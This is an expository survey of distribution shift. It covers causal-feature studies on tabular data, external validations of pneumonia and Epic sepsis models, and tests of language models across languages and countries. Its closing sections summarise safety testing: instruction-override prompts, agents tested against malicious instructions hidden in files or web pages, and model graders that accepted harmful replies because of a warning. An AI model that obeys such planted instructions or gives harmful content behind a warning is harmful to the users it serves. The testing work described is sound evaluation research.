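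TableShift and WhyShift seem to disagree more about whether accuracy in the source region predicts accuracy in the target. Across TableShift's tasks and 19 kinds of model, the correlation between the two was 0.81. Source accuracy and the change in how common the outcome is together explained 99% of the variation in target accuracy. In WhyShift's six moves between places, source accuracy explained 4% to 51% of the variation. But WhyShift compares models on one task and one move at a time, while TableShift pools 15 tasks. Some tasks are much easier than others in both source and target, which by itself produces a high correlation.

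The 99% figure describes a fit to 15 tasks after the fact, so it may not be reliable for forecasting, even when a developer knows from public statistics how common an outcome is in the target region. The outcome may also become more common for reasons other than label shift. Gardner and colleagues found that methods built to handle label shift did not remove the relation. General robustness methods sometimes reduced the drop in accuracy from source to target, but only by lowering accuracy in the source.

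### Testing the advice to use only causes

The advice to predict an outcome only from its causes is meant to avoid conditional shift. The three-classifier example counted against that advice, but it was artificial. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the advice on 16 real tasks, 14 of them from TableShift.

For every task, the researchers sorted the features into overlapping sets using published research and, for some clinical tasks, a doctor's advice. The causal set contains features that almost certainly influence the outcome and are unlikely to be influenced by it. For diabetes, these are sex, education, marital status and whether the person used to smoke. A wider "arguably causal" set adds features that plausibly influence the outcome, including some, like obesity, that the outcome may also influence. For five tasks, the researchers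 also listed effects of the outcome, such as high blood pressure in the diabetes task.

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

Nastl and Hardt trained 42,000 models for the main comparison. In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were the most accurate in both the source and the target domains, within the margin of error. Models that used the arguably causal features came next, and models that used only the causal features came last. In seven tasks, these last models often did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone.

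The causal models' lower accuracy did not generally come with a smaller drop in the target region. Their drop was significantly larger than the all-feature models' drop in seven tasks. It was clearly smaller only for death in hospital, where the causal models predicted the same outcome for every patient. Models using the arguably causal features had about the same drop as the all-feature models in 15 tasks.

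Most surprisingly, adding effects of the outcome to the causal features improved accuracy in the target domain in all five tasks. Used alone, these effects were almost useless, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly in the target domain.

Automatic methods did no better than expert judgement. IRM and four other causal training methods never beat ordinary models that used the arguably causal features. Algorithms that search for causes in data usually found none. One listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though the causation presumably runs the other way.

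The experts could have sorted the features wrongly, so Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models with altered feature sets. The conclusion held, except in the task about pupils' answers. In that task, removing the feature for the skill that a question tests, one of the clearest causes in the study, raised target accuracy.

WhyShift suggests that restricting a model to a few certain causes can create the conditional shift it was supposed to prevent, because it discards variables that carry information about everything else that matters, much as leaving out education did in West Virginia. Nastl and Hardt offer a complementary explanation for milder shifts: if one domain is just a reweighted version of another, the best predictor for the first is also the best for the second, so there is no reason to drop any feature.

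These results suggest that, for a developer without target labels, dropping features from a table only because they are not causes is unlikely to help. However, only three of the TableShift tasks involve a shift between geographic regions, and all three are within the United States.

### The worst-case defence

Nastl and Hardt stress that their findings do not contradict causal theory, because the theory promises something else. Let $h_C$ be the best model that uses all the causes of the outcome. The standard theorem says that for any other model $h$,

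$$\max_{P^*} R^*(h_C) \le \max_{P^*} R^*(h)$$

where the maximum covers every target region that one could produce by changing the features however one likes while leaving the mechanism for the outcome alone. The causal model has the lowest worst-case error. It may have a higher error in every region where anybody actually deploys it.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, illustrate the difference with a simulation. In a simplified version, the outcome is *y* = *x* + *s r* + noise, where *x* is the causal feature, *r* is a feature they designate as non-causal, and *s* is how strongly *r* relates to the outcome. *x*, *r* and the noise are independent with variance 1. In the source region *s* is 1, so a model with both features learns to predict *x* + *r*, while a causal model, which uses only *x*, predicts *x*. In the target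 region, their mean squared errors are 1 + (1 − *s*)² and 1 + *s*², respectively.

| Strength *s* in the target region | Error with both features | Error with the causal feature only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 (reversed) | 5 | 2 |

The causal model does better only if the other relation loses more than half its strength. Machlanski and colleagues tested the cases where that relation is unchanged and where it is reversed. In their own simulations, Nastl and Hardt also found that causal features do better only when the shift is strong.

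*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, 2024) argues on similar grounds that a benchmark can reveal the advantage of causal methods only if the non-causal correlations reverse or become much weaker in the test data. Nastl and Hardt suggest two problems where that may happen: using hospital data to predict pneumonia deaths outside hospital, and predicting hospital deaths after a change of record system. In both, the non-causal features partly reflect how a hospital works.

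Machlanski and colleagues also dispute whether Nastl and Hardt's causal features were stable. In the three tasks where causal models fell furthest behind, many features labelled causal had the largest conditional shifts, including birthplace and race in the income task. Many non-causal features had hardly any conditional shift. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels were wrong or unrecorded factors interfered.

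That is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't justify the advice, because the theorem requires every cause to be in the data, and developers can seldom establish that for people's incomes or health. Race, for example, can be a cause of income and still have a different effect in each state, depending on things the census does not record. Nastl and Hardt make a similar point about class size, which affected pupils' results much more in Tennessee than in California. Developers could instead check which relations are stable across several source regions, but this doesn't guarantee that they will hold in the target region.

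### Using a few target labels to choose

Causal knowledge may be more useful for narrowing the options than for making the final choice. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who has plenty of source data, a few labelled target cases and an incomplete idea of what will change.

Their example is a model that predicts skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms. The target population has a different range of skin tones, which changes how the first symptom looks. The second symptom may or may not change. The developer can therefore consider two models, one that uses only the causes and one that also uses the second symptom. The larger model is better if that symptom is stable, but otherwise only the smaller one is safe. The developer can train both on source data and use the target labels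 only to choose between them.

The number of labels this takes depends on the margin, the difference between the candidates' errors in the target region. For linear models, Kostin and colleagues prove that this number grows roughly as 1/margin, if there is enough source data and the mix of inputs has not changed too drastically. Ordinary cross-validation may need 1/margin². Ignoring constants, a margin of 0.01 would take about 100 labelled cases with their procedure and up to 10,000 with cross-validation.

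They also prove that no procedure can do fundamentally better. When the margin is too small for the available labels, no procedure can reliably pick the better candidate, but if there are only two candidates, the wrong one is worse by only that small margin. Large changes in the underlying mechanisms produce large margins, so causal knowledge is most useful, and needs the fewest labels, in the regions that differ most from the source. Without any labels, the skin-cancer developer knows only that one of two models should work.

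## Studies of clinical models at hospitals they were not trained on

A hospital that tests a finished model on its own patients can find out which of them were ill, so it can measure any failure and sometimes explain it. Researchers call the test an external validation if the hospital supplied none of the training data. In these tests, model performance has dropped a lot, a little or sometimes not at all.

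### A pneumonia model that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They used X-rays from Indiana only for testing. (The metal token that Geirhos and colleagues describe comes from this study.) The three sources supplied 158,323 images in all. According to the radiologists' reports, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed signs of pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

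The table gives each network's AUC on images it had not seen in training.

| Trained on | Mount Sinai | NIH | Mount Sinai and NIH pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The two networks that were each trained at a single hospital did significantly worse at the other hospital. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real drop in performance.

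The network trained on both hospitals had the highest AUC of the three in Indiana, 0.815, so training on two hospitals does not seem to have hurt it there. Its apparent drop was the largest of the three, but that drop is measured from its AUC of 0.931 on the pooled images, which was a misleading guide to how it would perform in Indiana. The same network scored only 0.805 on one hospital's images alone and 0.733 on the other's. About nine in ten of the pooled X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about four in five of the others came from NIH. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would by itself give an AUC of 0.861.

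Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of the Indiana ones. It could do this without the metal token. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Another network classified 6,254 portable X-rays from Mount Sinai by whether they came from inpatient wards or the emergency department, and made no errors. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours, which the team noticed only when they looked through the images by hand.

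To test whether networks would exploit such clues, the team built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia cases were divided between Mount Sinai and NIH. Each set had 10,000 patients from each hospital, and 5% of all patients had pneumonia. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, AUC was 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, AUC rose to 0.899 on images from the two hospitals but was only 0.641 in Indiana. The confidence intervals for the two Indiana figures overlap, so the drop in Indiana is less certain than the misleading improvement at the training hospitals.

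The natural difference in pneumonia rates had at least two causes. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Mount Sinai images were also labelled positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, while such a mention was less likely to lead to a positive label in the other datasets. Zech and colleagues did not have enough information about the patients to say how much each cause contributed.

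### The first Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors often cannot be sure at first that a patient has it. Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to more than half of American hospitals, offers a model that recalculates each patient's sepsis risk every 15 minutes. Epic based the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

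In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published a test of this version on nearly 40,000 hospitalisations there. Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It also missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed even more cases and its AUC would not have changed.

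Singh attributed this result to different definitions of sepsis rather than to the model failing to transfer to a new hospital. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and discarded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a less useful definition.

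Other results also suggest that the definition of sepsis mattered a great deal. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external tests of the first version have found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes the studies that found those two extremes. The study that found 0.83 identified sepsis by diagnosis codes. The other found an AUC of 0.62 when it included all predictions and 0.47 when it included only those made before treatment. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so it had partly learned to detect that a doctor already suspected an infection.

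Definitions do not explain all of the variation. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of the model's performance at nine hospitals, covering more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in patients who are already very sick.

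*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the same version of the model on 145,885 visits to two public emergency departments in Houston. The model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases when only alerts in the six hours before sepsis counted, and 41.5% when alerts at any time during the stay counted. In half of the patients who had both an alert and sepsis, the sepsis came first. Most of the patients were Hispanic or Black. Ostermayer and colleagues think that racial differences from the original population probably affected the results, but this is a guess because they don't report the model's accuracy by race.

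### Version 2, with local training

Epic released a second version in 2022. Each hospital can retrain it on its own records before use. The model's standard outcome is Sepsis-3, a research definition that combines signs of infection with signs of organ damage. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, all of which had retrained it.

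| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who developed sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score above which an alert catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of patients with an alert who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

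Epic's own tests had found AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the developer's figures were a reasonable guide. Version 2 also did better than version 1 at every site. But the study can't show how well version 2 would have transferred without retraining.

The alerts were live during the study, which could have made the model look more accurate than it was. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders were among the criteria used to identify sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the hospitals switched versions, which is some evidence against this bias.

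Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem with a silent trial, in which the model ran on live cases but clinicians did not see its scores. The trial covered 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system in the northeastern United States. The model's AUC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, the definition used in training. On the same patients, it was 0.94 for the definition that American hospitals use in quality reports and 0.85 for one designed for public-health surveillance. AUC differed almost as much between definitions as it did between Wong and colleagues' best and worst sites.

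The choice of patients had an even larger effect. Over two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home without being admitted, and very few of them had sepsis. These people are easy to rank below the seriously ill, so including them raises the overall AUC. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC for Sepsis-3 was only 0.75. Two hospitals could therefore report very different AUCs for equally good models if one counted all patients and the other counted only inpatients. Differences in patient mix may also have affected the comparison between Wong and colleagues' sites, since the typical stay lasted about five hours at Emory and MetroHealth, compared with almost a day or more at the other two.

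### When the ranking survives but the threshold fails

Michigan would need an alert threshold of 14 to catch the same share of sepsis cases that Emory catches with a threshold of 37. A model can rank patients well at both hospitals and still need different thresholds, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not their values.

Suppose a model's scores average 20 for healthy patients and 40 for ill ones, and are normally distributed in each group with a standard deviation of 10. AUC is then 0.92, and an alert threshold of 35 catches 69% of ill patients and clears 93% of healthy ones. At a second hospital, nurses record some measurements less often, which lowers every score by 10 points. The ranking of patients doesn't change, so AUC is still 0.92, but the old threshold now catches only 31% of ill patients and clears 99% of healthy ones. Lowering the threshold to 25 would restore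 the original performance, but the hospital would have to know that the threshold needs changing.

The review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* describes a model that distinguished COVID-19 from influenza and from healthy lungs. Its AUC was 0.91 on data like its training data and 0.90 on data from elsewhere. Its sensitivity fell from 87.9% to 83.4% and its specificity rose from 87.2% to 91.2%, as one would expect if the scores had shifted slightly and the threshold had stayed the same.

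The neck-fracture model that did poorly on older patients had a different problem. Its specificity fell from 94% to 70%, but its sensitivity hardly changed, from 85% to 86%. A uniform rise in scores would have increased sensitivity too, so the model probably gave higher scores to uninjured older people in particular, perhaps because ageing changes the spine. A higher threshold could reduce false alarms, but the model would then miss more fractures. According to the review, the design was 50 patients with fractures and 50 without. If the 70% comes from 50 uninjured patients, its 95% confidence interval is about 56% to 81%, still well below 94%.

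A prostate-cancer model in the same review transferred much better. Its AUC fell only from 0.95 to 0.91, its sensitivity from 96% to 95%, and its specificity from 68% to 67%. The review attributes this to the model's multicentre data. It also says that specificity fell most across its six studies, but only four of them report specificity, and it rose in two of those.

Calibration can fail even worse than a threshold. Zech and colleagues compared predicted probabilities of pneumonia with observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model the two rise together, with a slope of 1. The slope was 0.047 for the Mount Sinai network at NIH and 10.4 for the NIH network at Mount Sinai. Both networks still ranked patients at the other hospital better than chance, with AUCs of about 0.7. Pneumonia was about 28 times more common at Mount Sinai than at NIH, and each network had learned the rate at its own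 hospital. Correcting for prevalence would probably remove much of this error, but some would remain because the hospitals' labels meant different things.

### Intensive-care models across borders

*External validation of a deep-learning model to predict severe acute kidney injury* tested a deep-learning model and a simpler regression model on 10,596 patients at a university hospital in Amsterdam. Both models predict kidney injury from changes in urine output and were trained on two large American collections of intensive-care records. In Amsterdam, the deep-learning model had an AUC of 0.907, with 80% sensitivity and 89% specificity, and the regression model had an AUC of 0.877. Both results were comparable to those for the American patients, although the Dutch patients differed in many demographic and clinical characteristics.

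The choice of outcome, a type of kidney injury, probably helped. Doctors define it by low urine output, which hospitals in both countries measure in millilitres. Sepsis has no such measurement, so hospitals have to infer it from orders, codes and laboratory results, which all depend on local habits.

*Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock* (Tan, Froese and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work such a comparison requires. The model predicts septic shock, a severe form of sepsis in which blood pressure stays dangerously low. The researchers trained it on 40,248 admissions to a Boston hospital and tested it on 3,358 in Amsterdam, and also did the reverse. First they had to match the variables in two differently organised databases, convert units, remove implausible values and apply one definition of septic shock to both. They also rescaled each hospital's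 measurements using that hospital's own average and spread.

These steps remove some of the differences between hospitals that would be present in ordinary use. Rescaling, for example, corrects for a hospital whose readings are all somewhat high, but it requires a batch of unlabelled records from that hospital. Applying one definition everywhere reduces the effect of the target hospital's coding habits. A good result under these conditions would show that a carefully adapted model can transfer, but a hospital that installed the model without these steps might get worse results.

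Some teams retrain a model as soon as they move it to a new hospital. *Transferability and interpretability of the sepsis prediction models* describes a sepsis model that its developers trained on the Boston data and then took to a Chinese hospital. Most patient characteristics differed significantly between the two, so they retrained the model on the Chinese hospital's data to keep these differences from affecting its performance. Retraining was prudent, but differences in patient characteristics, which were also present in Amsterdam, do not prove that a model will fail, even when they are significant.

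### Scanners, stains and electrocardiographs

Differences in equipment are easier to investigate than differences in medical habits, because a developer can study them without knowing patients' outcomes. *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology* (Missaoui, Saadaoui and colleagues, 2026) reviews models that diagnose tumours from measured features of scans. The measurements depend on the X-ray tube's voltage, the strength of the MRI magnet, the thickness of each image slice and the software that reconstructs the image. Measures of brightness and texture are especially sensitive to these settings, while measures of a tumour's shape are usually more stable. Researchers can find the unstable features before training by scanning the same patients twice. Statistical corrections reduce scanner effects but have not eliminated them.

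Pathology has the same problem with slide scanners and, as in Camelyon17, with tissue dyes. Polit, Bahmad and colleagues (2026) write in *Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology* that foundation models trained on millions of slides generalise better across institutions, scanners and staining methods. They also describe a neural network that predicts from ordinary slides whether a breast tumour responds to oestrogen. It had an AUC of 0.92 on data from 3,474 patients in several countries.

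Pooled figures like this one need the same check as Zech and colleagues' 0.931. If oestrogen-sensitive tumours are more common at some hospitals than at others, a model can score better by recognising the hospital, but this will not help it at a new one. A developer can test whether a foundation model encodes the medical centre by training a small classifier to identify the hospital from the model's internal features. A positive result would be a warning, but it would not prove that the model will fail. In Zech and colleagues' experiment, the X-rays presumably still showed which hospital they came from when pneumonia was equally common at both, but this information no longer helped to predict pneumonia, and the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. The developer should therefore also calculate AUC separately within each hospital.

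Electrocardiogram (ECG) models analyse the heart's electrical signals for irregular rhythms, weak pumping and other problems. In *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz warn that performance can drop catastrophically at hospitals with different ECG machines if nobody standardises the recordings first. One widely used ECG collection has 360 samples per second and another has 1,000, while some commercial systems record 10,000. Developers can convert recordings to a single rate, but this may discard fine detail. A hospital knows which machines it owns, so a developer can at least check before release whether the training data included recordings from them.

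### How representative the evidence is

The radiology review cites an earlier review of 86 deep-learning algorithms, which found that 81% lost accuracy on outside data and that nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 in AUC. Of the figures here, these come closest to a general failure rate, but they cover only models that researchers tested elsewhere and wrote about.

Most models are never tested at another hospital. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* found external validation in only 84 of 572 studies. Of these, 77 used at least one American dataset, and 67 used MIMIC, a public collection of records from the Boston hospital in Tan and colleagues' study. Researchers use MIMIC because it is free and well documented. The evidence on intensive-care models therefore mostly concerns moves to or from one American teaching hospital, and it gives very little information about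 moves to a district hospital in a poorer country.

The tests are also mostly retrospective. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* reviewed 75 studies of intensive-care patients with sepsis. Only 27 included external validation, three were prospective, and 38 reported calibration. All six studies in the radiology review were retrospective. Old records leave out some problems that can occur in live use, such as a blood test result that arrives too late to inform a prediction.

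Published studies may understate how often models fail at new hospitals, because a company has little reason to publicise a failure at a customer's hospital. They may also overstate it, because a hospital has little to write about when a model works as advertised. We can't tell from the published studies which effect is larger.

### Which failures developers could have named beforehand

Epic's choice of outcome was probably the easiest problem to foresee. Anyone who knew that Epic timed the outcome from a clinician's action could have predicted that the model would look better in Epic's tests than at the bedside. Epic could have estimated the effect from its own source data by counting only predictions made before treatment. Similarly, developers of a pneumonia model like Zech and colleagues' could have calculated its AUC within each training hospital and known not to expect 0.931 elsewhere.

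A hospital can find other problems in its own records before installing the model. For example, it can check how quickly its laboratory returns blood counts, because Epic advises against relying on version 2 during a patient's first hour in hospital if no blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore had to exclude cases that met the definition of sepsis before the model could give a reliable score. These made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory.

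The study of nine hospitals linked high sepsis rates to poor performance in Epic's first model, and this link roughly predicted where version 2 would perform poorly. Version 2 later did worse at the two health systems with the most sepsis, although Oregon had a higher AUC than Michigan despite having more sepsis. Four sites are too few to conclude much more, and the relation may partly reflect how many mildly ill emergency patients each site counted.

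Michigan could not have predicted from these studies that it needed a threshold of 14. Oregon also runs a large academic hospital with many sepsis cases, but its threshold for the same sensitivity was 29. A hospital could use a silent trial to count the alerts each threshold would produce, but to count the sepsis cases caught, it would also need to know which patients developed sepsis.

Forecasts can also be too pessimistic. The kidney-injury models worked about as well on the Amsterdam patients as on the American ones, even though the two groups differed in so many ways that a cautious developer might well have predicted failure.

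## Tests of language models across languages and countries

A general-purpose language model has no clear boundary between its source and target regions, because it has learned from text written almost everywhere and its developers may not know how much of that text came from any one country. The hospital models, by contrast, learned from a few named places, so their developers could list the hospitals and scanners they had not covered.

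The language people use and the correct answer to a question can both change from one region to another, but they do not always change together. A user in Melbourne writes in English, but Australia has its own vaccine schedule and its own rules about which medicines it subsidises. A user in southern Nigeria might write in a language that hardly appears in the training data to ask how to melt butter, which works the same way everywhere. Dialect and ideas about what is offensive also vary, often within one country. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (Hu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) tests safety in Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil for Singapore alone.

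Some of these changes are conditional shifts. For example, the correct answer to "When should my daughter have this vaccine?" can differ between countries. If the user doesn't name the country, the model lacks a variable it needs, much as the Californian income model lacked a measure of English ability in Puerto Rico. If the user names the country, the model can still fail because it never learned the local rule.

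### Everyday questions

*Global PIQA* (2025) helps to distinguish errors caused by poor command of a language from errors caused by missing local knowledge. More than 350 researchers built this two-part benchmark of everyday common sense. For the first part, the team wrote 103 questions in English with as few cultural references as possible, and native speakers corrected machine translations into 131 language varieties. For the second, speakers supplied 100 questions for each of 136 varieties, mostly written directly in that variety. About 60% of these involve local food, customs or other culturally specific matters.

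Some commercial models of early 2026 averaged over 90% on both parts. But on the translated questions, even the best of them scored 68 percentage points lower in its worst language than in its best. Gemma 4 31B, the strongest tested model that anyone can download, averaged 88.1% in European languages and 60.5% in sub-Saharan African languages. The table shows the highest accuracy any model reached in each of six African languages.

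| Questions | Ekpeye | Idoma | Isoko | Urhobo | Lingala | Plateau Malagasy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated (guessing gives 25%) | 33% | 37% | 60% | 66% | 92% | 95% |
| Local (guessing gives 50%) | 65% | 75% | 96% | 89% | 72% | 76% |

The first four are languages of Nigeria, where many people also use English. A model could therefore work well for someone writing in English but do little better than guessing when the same person writes in Ekpeye, so a single forecast for Nigeria would be of little use. In Lingala and Plateau Malagasy, the models evidently understand the language but do worse on local questions. The team takes this as a sign of weaker cultural knowledge, but warns that the local questions are harder in some languages than in others.

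### Medical knowledge and local rules

*AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024) is a set of 15,275 medical questions in English, collected from contributors at more than 60 medical schools in 16 countries. GPT-4o scored 8.9 points lower on the multiple-choice questions contributed by experts than on questions from the American medical licensing exam, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 5.6 points lower. Olatunji and colleagues point out that diseases, symptoms and available treatments differ between regions, but the African questions may also just be harder. Models did better on questions that mentioned African places than on those that didn't, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they lacked local knowledge.

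*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models between July and October 2026 on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, such as which patients qualify for a subsidised medicine. Each model answered every question twice, first unaided and then with the text of the relevant rule. Unaided accuracy ranged from 51.5% for Llama 4 Maverick to 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra Pro. When given the rule, every model scored at least 90% on the questions that allowed this comparison. In 86% of the failures, the model was wrong unaided but right once it had the rule. The models could apply Australian rules but often had not learned the current ones.

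Epstein traced 153 of the wrong answers that ten models gave in July, but could not trace another 418. Of the traced answers, two thirds were older Australian rules, 22% were rules from other countries, and 12% matched no rule. All 28 models were wrong about one recently changed vaccine recommendation for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adults, and 25 gave the earlier rule. On a question about ear infections in Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children, eight models gave the antibiotic dose from another country's guidance.

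These errors suggest that developers could forecast some failures without running any tests. They could compare a country's rulebook with its older editions and with those of other countries, and expect errors wherever they differ. But such forecasts can be wrong. Epstein expected web search to hurt the models on questions where the easiest answer to find online was outdated or foreign. Instead, the scores of all ten models that could search the web rose to between 84% and 95%.

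In Epstein's tests on Australian questions, pooled accuracy was 87.6% on immunisation and screening but 56.0% on the subsidy rules, so a national average would have told a clinic little about accuracy on either topic. The share of questions that models answered wrongly instead of declining ranged from 6.6% to 47.8%, so the clinic could not rely on a model to decline questions it would get wrong. Epstein did not ask the same models similar questions about American rules, so the results do not show how much accuracy the models lose when used in Australia.

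### Refusing harmful requests

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by an international network of government bodies that test AI, including the safety institutes of Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom. The network tested two models from 2024, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts concerned privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. Human annotators counted a reply as acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm.

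The report does not identify which model was which. One gave acceptable replies 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. In every language, both models stayed within about 10 to 15 percentage points of their English results, so the choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of language. The models did worst on attempts to override instructions, where at least one model gave acceptable replies only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in their best other language, by about 8 and 14 points.

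Some differences do not show up in these rates. When a prompt raised the idea of denying girls an education, the English reply condemned it strongly, while the Farsi reply said that girls could benefit from education and disagreed only subtly, yet both counted as acceptable. The French annotators also found replies that were acceptable only because the model had misunderstood the request. A model may therefore seem safe in a language partly because it handles that language badly, and its replies could become less safe as it learns the language.

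The network's next exercise tested agents, which can use software tools to carry out a task. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tasks involved fraud or leaks of sensitive information. An agent passed if it refused a harmful task, ignored malicious instructions hidden in a file or web page, or completed a harmless task safely. Pass rates ranged from about 33% to 57% for one agent and from 14% to 35% for the other.

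Only the first agent did better in English overall, and neither showed a consistent pattern across languages and types of risk. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so many of the differences between languages may be due to chance. The pass rates also depend on competence as well as safety, because an agent that could not use a tool failed the task. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed for this reason. A low pass rate in Telugu therefore does not prove that the agent is more willing to commit fraud in that language.

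### What local experts notice

Cultural bias is hard to test from abroad, because an outsider may not recognise it. *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (IMDA, 2025) describes an exercise that IMDA, a Singapore government agency, ran in late 2024 with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. The participants were 54 specialists from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology. They looked for stereotypes in the replies of four models (Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, Aya and SEA-LION), first in English and then in a language of their own country. The organisers told them to write as ordinary users would and not to try to break the models.

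In one case, a participant asked for a dialogue between three Singaporean prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian one and the drug user a Malay one. The story repeats Singaporean stereotypes about which ethnic group has which vice, but a reader in Ohio might see nothing wrong with it. Participants in China, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam prioritised bias about geography, while those in India, Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore prioritised bias about religion.

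Participants flagged 829 replies in English and 1,380 in the regional languages. Annotators agreed that the reply was biased in 49.2% of the English cases and 67.2% of the others. IMDA concludes that safeguards may be weaker outside English, but it treats the figures only as indicative. The percentages cover only replies that participants had flagged, so they do not measure how often ordinary users would encounter bias. IMDA's staff and associates judged the English replies, while each country appointed an annotator for its own language. Some of the 18-point difference could therefore come from stricter annotators, or from participants expressing themselves better in their own language.

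The next edition of the challenge shifted its focus from stereotypes to data leaks in finished applications and had more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). In GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, an IMDA official warns that safeguards that seem robust in English "can quietly fail when users switch languages".

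### When a model does the grading

Human annotators are expensive, so developers often have another language model grade the replies. In Vij and colleagues' exercise, the model grader disagreed with the human annotators in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but in no more than 5% in English. In the most common disagreement, the reply gave harmful information after a warning, and the grader accepted it because of the warning.

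Errors like this can hide a regional failure. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 10% of test prompts in English and 20% in Japanese. If the grader catches nine in ten of the harmful English replies but only half of the Japanese ones, the measured rates will be 9% and 10%, and the developer will conclude that the safeguards work about equally well in both languages.

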